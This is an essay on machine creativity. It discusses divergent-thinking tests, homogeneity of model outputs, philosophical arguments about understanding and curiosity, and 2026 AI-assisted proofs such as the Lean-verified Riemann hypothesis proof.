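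### Divergent thinking tests

Divergent thinking is psychologists' term for the ability to think of many different answers to an open question. In 2023 Erik Guzik and colleagues compared eight sessions of GPT-4 with 24 students on the Torrance tests, which are among the best-known tests of this ability and long predate language models. GPT-4's best session matched or beat the best student on every measure. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it was small and the model is several generations old.

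The largest comparison uses the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the answer by how far apart the words are in meaning, which it estimates from how people use them in text. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people. The best models scored above the human average. But according to The Brighter Side's *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*, the more creative half of the participants, taken together, outscored every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. A 2024 preprint by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues already reported the main result, so the study offers little evidence about the models of late 2026.

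Using this test on machines raises a more serious problem. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a computer draw nouns at random from a dictionary database, and these nouns scored higher than every family of language models they tested.

The test is still useful for people, because they cannot easily pick words at random from a whole dictionary, and those who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of creativity. A high score is therefore indirect evidence that a person is creative. But a machine can get a high score without any judgement, just as shuffling a pack of cards can produce an order that has never occurred before.

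Nakajima and colleagues therefore changed the task. The ten words must still differ from one another but must also relate to a given word. For "unity", the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the given word. Smaller families of models generally did best, while the answers of more advanced ones stayed closer to the given word and varied less. The researchers suspect that the training that makes models more helpful also makes their answers less creative, an explanation that fits Lu and colleagues' finding about the creativity index.

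Other comparisons of people and models on divergent thinking contradict one another. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes this mostly to differences in method. Models now seem able to do well on many of these tests. But the tests' value depends on what a good score usually indicates in people, and it may not indicate the same thing in a model.

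### The same metaphor from many models

A model could write a good metaphor and still be a poor source of ideas if it gave everyone the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically the same.

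Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Two models from the same company gave the same motto in response to one request: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are similar but question what to compare them with. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, only 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles an advertisement for a phone case. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request,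 such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them were above 0.8.

That explains much, but not all, of the effect. Pairs in the original study were still two to three times as likely to be above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80 per cent of the metaphors mentioned a river. The weaver was one of many less common comparisons, along with a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

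Neither study shows that people would be more varied than the models. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that keeps using it may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but dropped the data because the team suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

They also tried different instructions, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, leaving out answers that were hard to classify. The instructions therefore made less common metaphors more frequent, but they did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

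This hardly matters to one person who wants one metaphor, but it matters more if millions of people ask the same few models for ideas. The ideas could be excellent, but they would be less varied than ideas from many different sources.

### Cropley's ceiling

Some critics think models are unoriginal because of how they work. In the newsletter Beautiful Minds, the writer asked Claude for the most creative sentence it could write and got one about a childhood kept "in a jar of fireflies". The writer then asked for the most creative sentence in human history and thought the result was even worse. The writer argues that this happens because a model selects what is typical, and originality requires rarity.

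David Cropley, who studies creativity and innovation at the University of South Australia, turned this idea into a mathematical argument in 2025. We can set it out like this:

1. Something is creative to the extent that it is both new and effective, so its creativity is its novelty multiplied by its effectiveness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A language model chooses the next word by its probability, p. A probable word fits the context, so its effectiveness is p.
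3. An improbable word is more novel, so its novelty is 1 − p.
4. The creativity of the choice is therefore p × (1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Cropley concludes that language models cannot score above a quarter of the full scale, a level he equates roughly with that of a good amateur.

The arithmetic is correct, and the first step only puts the standard definition into numbers. The problem is in the second and third steps, which together make effectiveness fall by exactly as much as novelty rises, so nothing could score highly on both. But move 37 was an excellent move, and AlphaGo estimated that a person would play it about once in 10,000 times. With that estimate as p, Cropley's formula would give the move a creativity score of about 0.0001. Simonton's formula avoids this because it uses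 separate numbers for how useful an idea is and how readily it comes to mind.

Another problem with the argument is that it applies to human writers too, because we could estimate the probability of their next word. If a word's effectiveness equalled its probability, no word by Shakespeare could score above 0.25 either. Cropley could correctly answer that only the model uses the probability to choose its words, but how a writer chooses a word does not determine how good the word is.

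The formula gives even stranger results for whole texts. Suppose a model writes a hundred words, each with a probability of 0.5, so that every word has the highest possible score. The probability of the passage is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. If we apply the formula to the passage instead of the words, its effectiveness and creativity are both practically zero, even if it is a very good poem. We generally judge poems and proofs as wholes, and an unusual whole can consist of ordinary words.

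Nakajima and colleagues' revised task provides the closest evidence on whether novelty and effectiveness trade off. More advanced models tended to produce more fitting but less varied words, so there is some tension between the two. But part of that tension comes from the task, since ten words cannot all be close to "unity" and very far from one another. The results don't support a fixed exchange rate between novelty and effectiveness, let alone one that holds for every kind of work.

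A model can also try more than one answer. In a system like AlphaEvolve, an improbable program that works is worth as much as a probable one. Cropley's argument does not establish a limit on how creative models can be, though it describes a real tendency that the rivers and the fireflies also illustrate.

### Learned and random recombination

The professor's frame at Lagado and a language model both put existing words into new orders. The frame is no more likely to produce a good sentence than a bad one of the same length, but training on human writing has made the model far more likely to produce sensible sentences than nonsense, so its variations are directed in Kronfeldner's sense. Langland-Hassan compares such a network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When you strum it, the notes harmonise, and this is not an accident even if you did not intend that particular sound.

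Training of this kind tunes a model to what people have usually written, which is not quite the same as what is good. This probably explains why its output is much better than random words and why much of it is bland. Langland-Hassan similarly thinks that training on practically everything may leave a model without a voice of its own. He expects people to train more distinctive models on smaller, carefully chosen collections.

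Cope thinks human composers work in fundamentally the same way. According to the blog Thinking in Terms Of, he holds that all composers borrow from their predecessors and contemporaries, whether they know it or not. At some level this has to be true, since every English novel recombines the same 26 letters. The size of the pieces and the basis for combining them matter more. EMI reused whole fragments of Chopin under rules Cope wrote. Dylan took tunes and a manner of singing from Guthrie, but often used them in songs about things Guthrie never saw.

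Chiang would stress that last difference. People write from their own experience as well as from their reading, and he imagines a future AI that writes good prose only from its experience of the world. He also describes a writer's first draft as an original idea badly expressed, and says the writer senses how far it falls short of what they meant. That sense guides the rewriting, and Chiang thinks people lack it when they start from a chatbot's text.

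These are real differences between a novelist and a chatbot, but neither separates people from machines in general. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, though Go is a very narrow kind of experience. Language models can revise their drafts, though Epoch AI's tests suggest they are still poor at judging those drafts. The recombining itself seems to differ only in degree, from shuffled beats to EMI's mazurka to Dylan's songs. If human creation differs in kind, the reason must be something else, such as understanding what one has made or wanting to say something.

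## Understanding what one has made

A language model can write a poem that is new and good, and many people will still say that it had no idea what it was writing. If they are right, and if creating something takes such an idea, the model did not create the poem. The argument has four steps:

1. To create something, a maker must grasp why the result is good.
2. A computer manipulates symbols according to their form, whatever they mean.
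3. Manipulating symbols in this way does not amount to grasping anything.
4. So a computer does not create.

The second step is true of the hardware, since a circuit responds to voltages the same way whether they represent a sonnet or a tax return. Philosophers disagree about the first and third steps.

### The Spanish poem and the Chinese room

Hertzmann's essay describes a worker who writes a Spanish poem by following rules, without knowing Spanish. This example seems to support the third step. The worker would not notice if a smudge in the rules turned *mar* (sea) into *mal* (evil), and would be equally content to hand in nonsense or an excellent poem.

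Searle's original 1980 thought experiment was about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, follows the instructions, and passes back other shapes, which are answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer following the same rules would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

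Helliwell notes that Boden drew on the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of what answers the questions, as a neuron is only one part of a brain. The whole system, including the book and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would then have two sets of abilities that are barely connected. He might tell you in English that he likes the weather and write in Chinese that he doesn't, without knowing that he had contradicted himself.

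With the poem, we also have to consider who wrote the rules. If a Spanish poet wrote them so tightly that every roll of the dice selects one of the poet's own lines, the poet was creative and the worker only copied. But if the rules are the weights of a trained language model, printed on paper, nobody composed them. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so a worker doing one a second, day and night, would take more than 4,000 years to produce a single token. When we picture a clerk with a thick manual, it seems obvious that neither the clerk nor the manual understands Spanish, but this intuition may be less reliable for a calculation so much larger.

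None of this establishes that the system understands. But if someone passes the worker a note in Spanish asking for a better third line, and the rules are good enough, a line will eventually come back that keeps the metre and removes a cliché. The worker won't know that the line is better, yet the procedure as a whole will have distinguished a better line from a worse one, which the typing monkeys could never do.

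Hertzmann would probably call this a good imitation. He compares AI to a helicopter, which hovers like a hummingbird but is a poor model of how the bird works. Still, a helicopter really does hover, so the comparison doesn't rule out machine understanding. A machine could understand through a completely different mechanism if understanding is like hovering, though no amount of skill would be enough if it is more like being a bird.

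### Flair, and whether skill is enough

Gaut's own argument against creative computers depends on Searle's. Besides originality and value, Gaut thinks creativity requires flair, which he defines by the cases it rules out. Spilled paint and mechanical search are two of them. Another is painting by numbers, which leaves no room for individual judgement. The last is the chimpanzee, or small child, who goes on adding paint until somebody takes the picture away. The trainer picks the moment when the picture looks good, so the chimpanzee has not evaluated anything. (Helliwell mentions reports of chimpanzees who refuse to go on once a picture is finished, so Gaut may have been unfair to some of them.)

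Helliwell turns these exclusions into four requirements:

- a relevant purpose
- some degree of understanding or skill
- judgement in applying any rules
- "an evaluative ability directed to the task at hand"

Gaut argued in 2010 that computers cannot be creative if creative activity requires some understanding and Searle is right that computers have none. One could reject Searle's claim, but Helliwell instead points out that Gaut sometimes requires only understanding *or* skill, and that requiring skill alone would exclude the cases Gaut wants to exclude. Gaut says a skill is an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Helliwell thinks some trained image generators meet all four conditions, because few programs can make good pictures, critics and buyers have praised the results, and the generators improved through repeated attempts.

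This would not help if skill itself required understanding. Helliwell replies that a great actor may be unable to explain acting, great athletes often make poor coaches, and a good coach may be very bad at the sport.

These examples show that people can do something well without being able to explain it, but they do not quite show that skill is possible without understanding. A footballer who cannot explain how to take a free kick can still see that the last one went too high and aim lower next time. Most people would call that a practical understanding of free kicks. So the examples suggest that creative people need practical understanding but can manage without the kind needed to explain what they do.

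Helliwell's treatment of evaluation is also a little generous. When two networks train against each other, the detector judges the generator's pictures, but developers normally need it only during training, so the finished generator usually produces pictures without evaluating them. Many diffusion models stop after a number of steps set by a person, which is uncomfortably similar to the trainer removing the chimpanzee's picture. The case for language models is stronger because they learn when to end a text and can read and revise a draft.

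### Kelly on changing what counts as good

Gaut considers the maker's abilities, while Sean Dorrance Kelly considers the work's effect on a community. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Kelly argues that the most fundamental kind of creativity changes what people count as good. A concert Arnold Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but his techniques later appeared in film scores and jazz.

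Kelly grants that a machine could produce music as strange as Schoenberg's by altering its own rules of composition. But people accepted Schoenberg's music because they could hear in it a vision of what modern life should be. Kelly thinks it would be a mistake to hear a machine's music that way, because an algorithm is not a moral agent and so has no vision to express. Any greatness in its output would be an accident, as it would be if a monkey typed *Othello*.

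The monkey is a poor comparison, because training makes a network's good outputs much more likely than chance would. Without that comparison, the argument depends on Kelly's view that having a human mind is more than running the right algorithms, which his opponents deny. Kelly also says that the artist need not be conscious of responding to the times, as long as we can interpret the work as doing so. Creativity then depends partly on the interpreter. Kelly admits that people may one day credit machines with creativity, but says that they would then have "denigrated" themselves.

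Kelly's standard is also very high. He grants that Oscar Straus, whose operettas didn't change how anyone thought about music, was creative in an everyday way. He even says AlphaGo is creative in some important sense, though he calls Go a "toy domain" because nobody can dispute what counts as winning. His argument therefore allows machines to be creative in many ways that fall short of Schoenberg's.

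### Three meanings of "understanding"

Understanding can mean being able to use an idea correctly in new cases, as a pupil who understands long division can divide numbers that were not in the textbook. It can also mean being able to explain one's work and revise it for good reasons, or it can mean the experience of something making sense.

Machines now show much of the ability to apply ideas to new cases. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a test for which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, attempted the problems, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and writing quality. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. The ability can still have odd gaps, as the Go programs' failure to recognize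 rings of stones showed.

AI systems have a mixed record of explaining their results. Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI-written proofs close to flawless, but says the texts often dwell on trivialities and rush or even obscure the most novel steps. OpenAI's mathematical papers were hard enough to follow that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them in *oai-math-revised*. Even a clear explanation may not describe how the result was found. Tao calls current AI tools quite opaque about their own problem-solving, although Poincaré could not say much either about where the idea he had on the omnibus came from.

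Nobody knows whether any machine has experienced understanding, and no accepted test for it exists. A model's statement that it has just seen the point of something is weak evidence of that experience, because the model learned to write from people who say such things.

The four-step argument seems weaker if "grasping why a result is good" has the same meaning throughout. If it means being able to use that knowledge in new cases, the first step is plausible, but the third is doubtful, because computers do this by manipulating symbols. If it means being able to explain why the result is good, the first step excludes too many creative people. Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of the most creative mathematicians of his century, filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs. He may have had reasons he never wrote down, but his reputation doesn't depend on whether he did.

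That leaves the feeling of understanding, which machines may well lack. But creating does not seem to require it, since people also have this feeling when they are mistaken. A defender of the argument could reply that people in the arts judge their work by what they feel. Comic writers know that a joke works because they find it funny, and Poincaré thought mathematicians used their sense of beauty in a similar way. People may judge this way, but that would count against machines only if there were no other way to judge. EMI, a program that felt nothing as it chose the notes, composed a mazurka that moved Hofstadter.

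### Seventeen million lines

People easily confuse doubts about whether a machine understands the poems it writes with doubts about whether the poems are any good. In mathematics we can separate the two, because we can establish that a proof is correct without deciding whether its maker understands it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula's estimate is too high by 38,263. Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It is equivalent to saying that, from x = 2,657 onwards, the estimate is never wrong by as much as

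√x × ln x / 8π,

which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. Mathematicians had checked this for enormous numbers, but checking can't cover all of them.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how they shared the work: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no paper explained it. Alpöge at first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. Landymore gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

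The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. One checker verified the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

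No human had read it in that time, and none has read all of it since. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People immediately began trying to understand the proof, mostly with the help of AI. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), an account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of November 22 derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code guarantees that the theorem is true, but readers of that draft still had to take the hardest part on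 trust.

Nobody could follow the proof that worked, but mathematicians could read a rival proof from the same week, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI in 940 pages. Experts understood it well enough to discover that it did not work. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed and one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the argument assumed what it set out to prove.

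### Five pages

Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains that Claude found its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. Anthropic released the counterexample, which is only five pages long, twelve days after Claude found it.

We can also see where one of the ideas came from. In October, OpenAI published a result about hyperinvariant subspaces. An invariant subspace of an operator T is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with T also maps the subspace into itself. (Two operators commute if the order in which you apply them doesn't matter.) An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have many invariant ones, so OpenAI's problem was the easier of the two. Claude read OpenAI's construction on November 5, while it was working on its own.

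Both constructions combine blocks that act on finite-dimensional spaces, and both have to control how the blocks interact. OpenAI kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with T. A projection P maps the whole space onto a subspace. If P commutes with T, then T(Px) = P(Tx) for every x, so T never moves anything out of that subspace. Such a subspace is called invariant, and Claude had to avoid creating one. It instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and obtained T as the limit of a sequence of such operators on larger and larger spaces.

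Adapting someone else's idea and replacing the one part that would have ruined it is good evidence of understanding, in the sense of using an idea correctly in a new case. A mathematician who did the same would get credit for seeing what mattered in the earlier proof. The Riemann proof may contain equally good evidence, but nobody can yet point to the lines where it appears.

People can also check the shorter proof by reading it. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, went through it line by line on video for over an hour. Lausson (2026), in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*, reports that Tao accepted the proof but was wary of relying on computer verification. His wariness has some basis, because a checker confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that it is the statement people care about. Anthropic's own files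 list small differences between the paper and the Lean version, such as the sense in which the operators converge to T. Go Check Yourself examined the formal statement and confirmed that it answers the original question about Hilbert spaces.

### Kelly's dilemma

In 2019 Kelly posed a dilemma about such cases, using the example of a machine that proves an important theorem. If experts can follow the proof, the machine may count as a creative mathematician, but it has not massively surpassed us. If they cannot, the result is not a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone, and the mathematical community will refuse to endorse what its experts do not understand.

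The community endorsed the Riemann proof within a day, which contradicts the prediction in the second half. Kelly could say that the community was wrong to endorse it, and he did warn against "ceding social authority to machines". But then he would be recommending how to use the word "proof" rather than describing how mathematicians behave.

The first half has a different problem. Following a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Tao needed little more than an hour to go through an argument that nobody had found for decades. A machine could therefore be far better than people at finding proofs even if people could follow every proof it found, and Kelly's dilemma was about whether machines can *outdo* us. He seems committed to saying that the maker of the five-page proof might well be creative.

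### What a verified proof leaves out

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede explain why many mathematicians were unhappy with results they had long wanted. Some of the reasons are practical, such as young mathematicians' fears for their careers and companies' announcing results before the usual review. But De Toffoli and Duede think the deeper reason concerns what a proof is for. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass those ideas on to others. The proof also gave readers their own reason to believe the theorem, because in principle they could work through it without trusting anyone.

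A formal proof preserves part of this. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. They do have to trust the checker, but several people wrote different ones, which give the same result. However, the person running the checker does not learn why the theorem holds.

Whether the result still counts as a proof depends on which of two traditions one follows. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. By that standard the Lean code is a better proof than nearly anything in a journal, since mathematicians almost never write out every step. Nesterov also points out that people already accept a formal standard for computer programs. Nobody can tell what chess knowledge a network contains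 by looking at its numbers, but everyone accepts it as a program that plays chess.

Tao answers that finding a proof is only part of the job. In his account, a result goes through five stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls the later work proof digestion. While proofs were scarce, counting them was a fair measure of progress, because nobody could find many without also advancing the later stages. Machines can now produce proofs faster than anyone can digest them, and Tao expects this to cause a kind of indigestion.

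Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) likewise proposes giving a "motivated explanation" as much academic credit as new proofs have earned. Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", he writes, even if a computer has verified it.

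Tao expects AI writing to improve, but that may not solve the problem, because he also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, they tend to leave traces of the hard parts, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

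### The machine's understanding and ours

Most of these complaints are about what people have failed to understand, which is poor evidence about the maker. In 1831 the referee Siméon Poisson rejected Évariste Galois's paper on solving equations because he could not follow it. Galois died the next year, and the paper was not published until 1846. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Galois's framework later transformed algebra, while Niels Henrik Abel's earlier proof about such equations is now practically forgotten. Galois was already creative before 1846, when other people began to understand his work.

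Galois understood his own paper. The machine may not have understood its proof in the Riemann case, but we can't conclude that from the fact that people cannot read it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) observes that Tao's stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics once it exists as a claim, not how somebody came up with the idea.

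The complaints bear on creativity in one way, because the standard definition requires a creative product to be valuable. If much of a proof's value lies in the insight it gives, an unreadable proof is less valuable than a readable one. That is a fair reason to rank the five pages above the 17 million lines as mathematics, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem. That judgement may change. If Rubinstein and others find a beautiful idea in the code, the value will have been there all along, and so will whatever led Claude and Alpöge to that idea.

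A better way to find out what the machine understood would be to ask it to work on its own proof. Someone who understands an argument can usually tell which parts matter, what would fail if one of them changed, and where else the method might apply. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the Riemann method to families of related functions, though the result still depends on three published theorems. By then, Sernau's team and Claude had removed more than 98 per cent of the original lines. Both were joint efforts, so we cannot tell from them how well a model would have done alone, but deciding that a line is unnecessary takes some understanding of what the other lines do.

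## Curiosity and choosing one's own problems

People posed both of the famous problems that Claude helped to settle in November 2026. Six days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why nobody has heard of an AI coming up with a question on a par with that hypothesis. Häggström (2026) reports the conversation in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* and accuses the researcher of moving the goalposts.

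The charge is only partly fair, because the complaint that machines answer questions but do not ask them is much older than the proof. In the 1960s, Picasso reportedly called calculating machines useless because "they can only give you answers". In an interview on the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* page, the DeepMind co-founder, who shared the 2024 chemistry prize, said that AI systems could not work out the right question or conjecture, and that people had to. Häggström's colleague did raise the standard, from asking a good question to asking one of the greatest in mathematics.

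Häggström also replies that AI cannot yet meet that standard, almost by definition, because a problem takes years to acquire so much prestige and the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. Riemann's own question also took time to become famous. He raised it in passing in a short paper, remarking that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts because he did not need one. It owes much of its fame to David Hilbert, who put it on his list of important unsolved problems in 1900.

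But a question can be good before it is famous, and specialists can often tell fairly soon whether a new conjecture is worth their time. A fairer test would be whether experts have chosen to work on any question a machine has posed.

Some evidence suggests that finding problems matters to human creativity. In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students in Chicago a collection of 27 objects and asked them to arrange some of them and draw the result. Some students handled many objects and kept changing their idea of the drawing after they had begun. Judges found these students' drawings more original, and the students also tended to be more successful as artists seven years later. The study was small, and it does not show whether looking for problems made them better artists or whether better artists do more of it.

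### Questions that machines have posed

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that chose its own topics in mathematics. It started with about a hundred basic ideas, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for developing them. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for interest, and worked on the one with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the idea of a divisor, it looked at numbers with very few divisors, which led it to the primes, and then at numbers with very many. Lenat did not know anyone had studied numbers with very many divisors, but Ramanujan had published a long paper on them in 1915. AM also conjectured that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had done in 1742.

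AM's discoveries were new to the program but not to the world, and after a while they became dull. Lenat thought they became dull because AM could invent new concepts but not new rules of thumb for exploring them.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, posed questions that were new to everyone, in the form of conjectures about graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988, and other mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures. Later versions kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph in the program's memory and, for at least one of them, was more precise than all the conjectures already kept. This removed many statements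 that were true but not worth proving.

Machines have posed questions that experts valued, although Fajtlowicz had decided that the questions would be inequalities between certain properties of graphs. None of these questions was as important as the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had assumed in proving hundreds of other theorems.

Today's far more capable systems still mostly work on questions that people give them. VentureBeat's survey of that month's results, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), says that human researchers "still set the agenda" and supply the initial strategies. According to *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy thinks current models cannot make the intellectual leap to a new idea. He said this in August, before Claude found its counterexample to the invariant subspace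 problem. The counterexample is some evidence that models can find new ideas, but not that they can find new questions.

However, answering a hard question usually involves asking easier ones. A mathematician who cannot prove a theorem directly looks for another statement that would imply it and may be easier to prove. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably contain thousands of intermediate statements that nobody has posed yet. A system that proposes such statements is asking questions, though only because the answers would help solve a problem that somebody else chose.

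The same is true of scientific hypotheses. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes an AI "co-scientist" that arrived at the same explanation for one aspect of antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing. The researchers clearly valued the hypothesis, because it was their own, but they had already chosen the puzzle it explained.

### Inventing a game as good as Go

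Hassabis has long used the game of Go to explain what is missing from AI. In the most recent version, from March 2026, he calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential, but says that true invention would require a system to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". In June Semafor reported a related test, which Hassabis calls the Einstein test. A model would pass if it could rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had. Existing models' training data covers relativity, so developers would have to train a model only on texts from before 1905. If that model failed, the reason might be that it had much less text to learn from.

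A program has already invented a game that people play. In about 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi recombined the rules of existing board games, played each new game against itself, and scored the results on dozens of features, such as how long the outcome stayed in doubt. One of its games, Yavalath, later went on sale. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row, but loses by making three in a row before that. You can therefore win by threatening to make four in a row when your opponent can block you only by making three in a row.

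Yavalath is not as deep as Go, but hardly any game by a human inventor is either. Nobody knows who invented Go, or whether any one person did. People have played it for well over two thousand years. Early boards were smaller, and players discovered much of the game's depth only by studying it for centuries. Hassabis's test has the same difficulty as the demand for another Riemann hypothesis, because it compares a new invention with one whose merits people have had a very long time to discover.

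### Brainard's argument from curiosity

Brainard offers an explanation of why a machine might not ask questions of its own, which is that it does not want to know anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Creativity is successful exploration, in which the maker comes to know or understand something.
2. It is also an exercise of agency, and it would be very surprising if what the agent is trying to do had nothing to do with what it learns. So a creative agent is trying, at least in part, to find something out.
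3. To be motivated to find things out is to be curious.
4. The AI models available in the summer of 2023 were not curious.
5. So those models were not creative.

To support the first step, Brainard's *What is Creativity?* quotes artists and scientists, from Henri Matisse to Alexander Graham Bell, who describe their work as exploring. The same paper imagines a comedian who thinks of a joke, writes it down, and then realises she heard it in someone else's act. She set out to explore but only returned to something she had already heard, so she was not creative.

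The second step is the weakest. It gives us reason to expect that creative people are usually curious, but it does not rule out exceptions. Brainard's two carpenters do not help much, because the one who builds the dollhouse creatively is also curious, while the other follows a plan and works only for the commission. We need the case of a carpenter who improvises brilliantly but cares only about the money.

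Samuel Johnson is a possible example. He wrote his novel *Rasselas* in the evenings of a single week in 1759 to pay for his mother's funeral, and he later said that "no man but a blockhead ever wrote, except for money". Brainard requires only that curiosity be part of the motive, and could reply that once Johnson started writing, he must have wanted to find out how the story should go. No doubt he did, but perhaps only because he had to finish the book.

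If that is enough, curiosity can just be looking for what one needs to know to do a job. If creative people must instead want to know things for their own sake, Brainard's condition may exclude much excellent work by people who needed the money.

A well-known experiment suggests that motives affect creativity. In a study Teresa Amabile published in 1985, 72 writers each wrote two short poems. Before the second poem, some of them ranked a list of reasons for writing that were all about rewards such as money and fame. Judges rated these writers' second poems as less creative, on average, than those of the other writers. The experiment doesn't settle whether curiosity is necessary for creativity, because the writers who had thought about rewards still produced poems.

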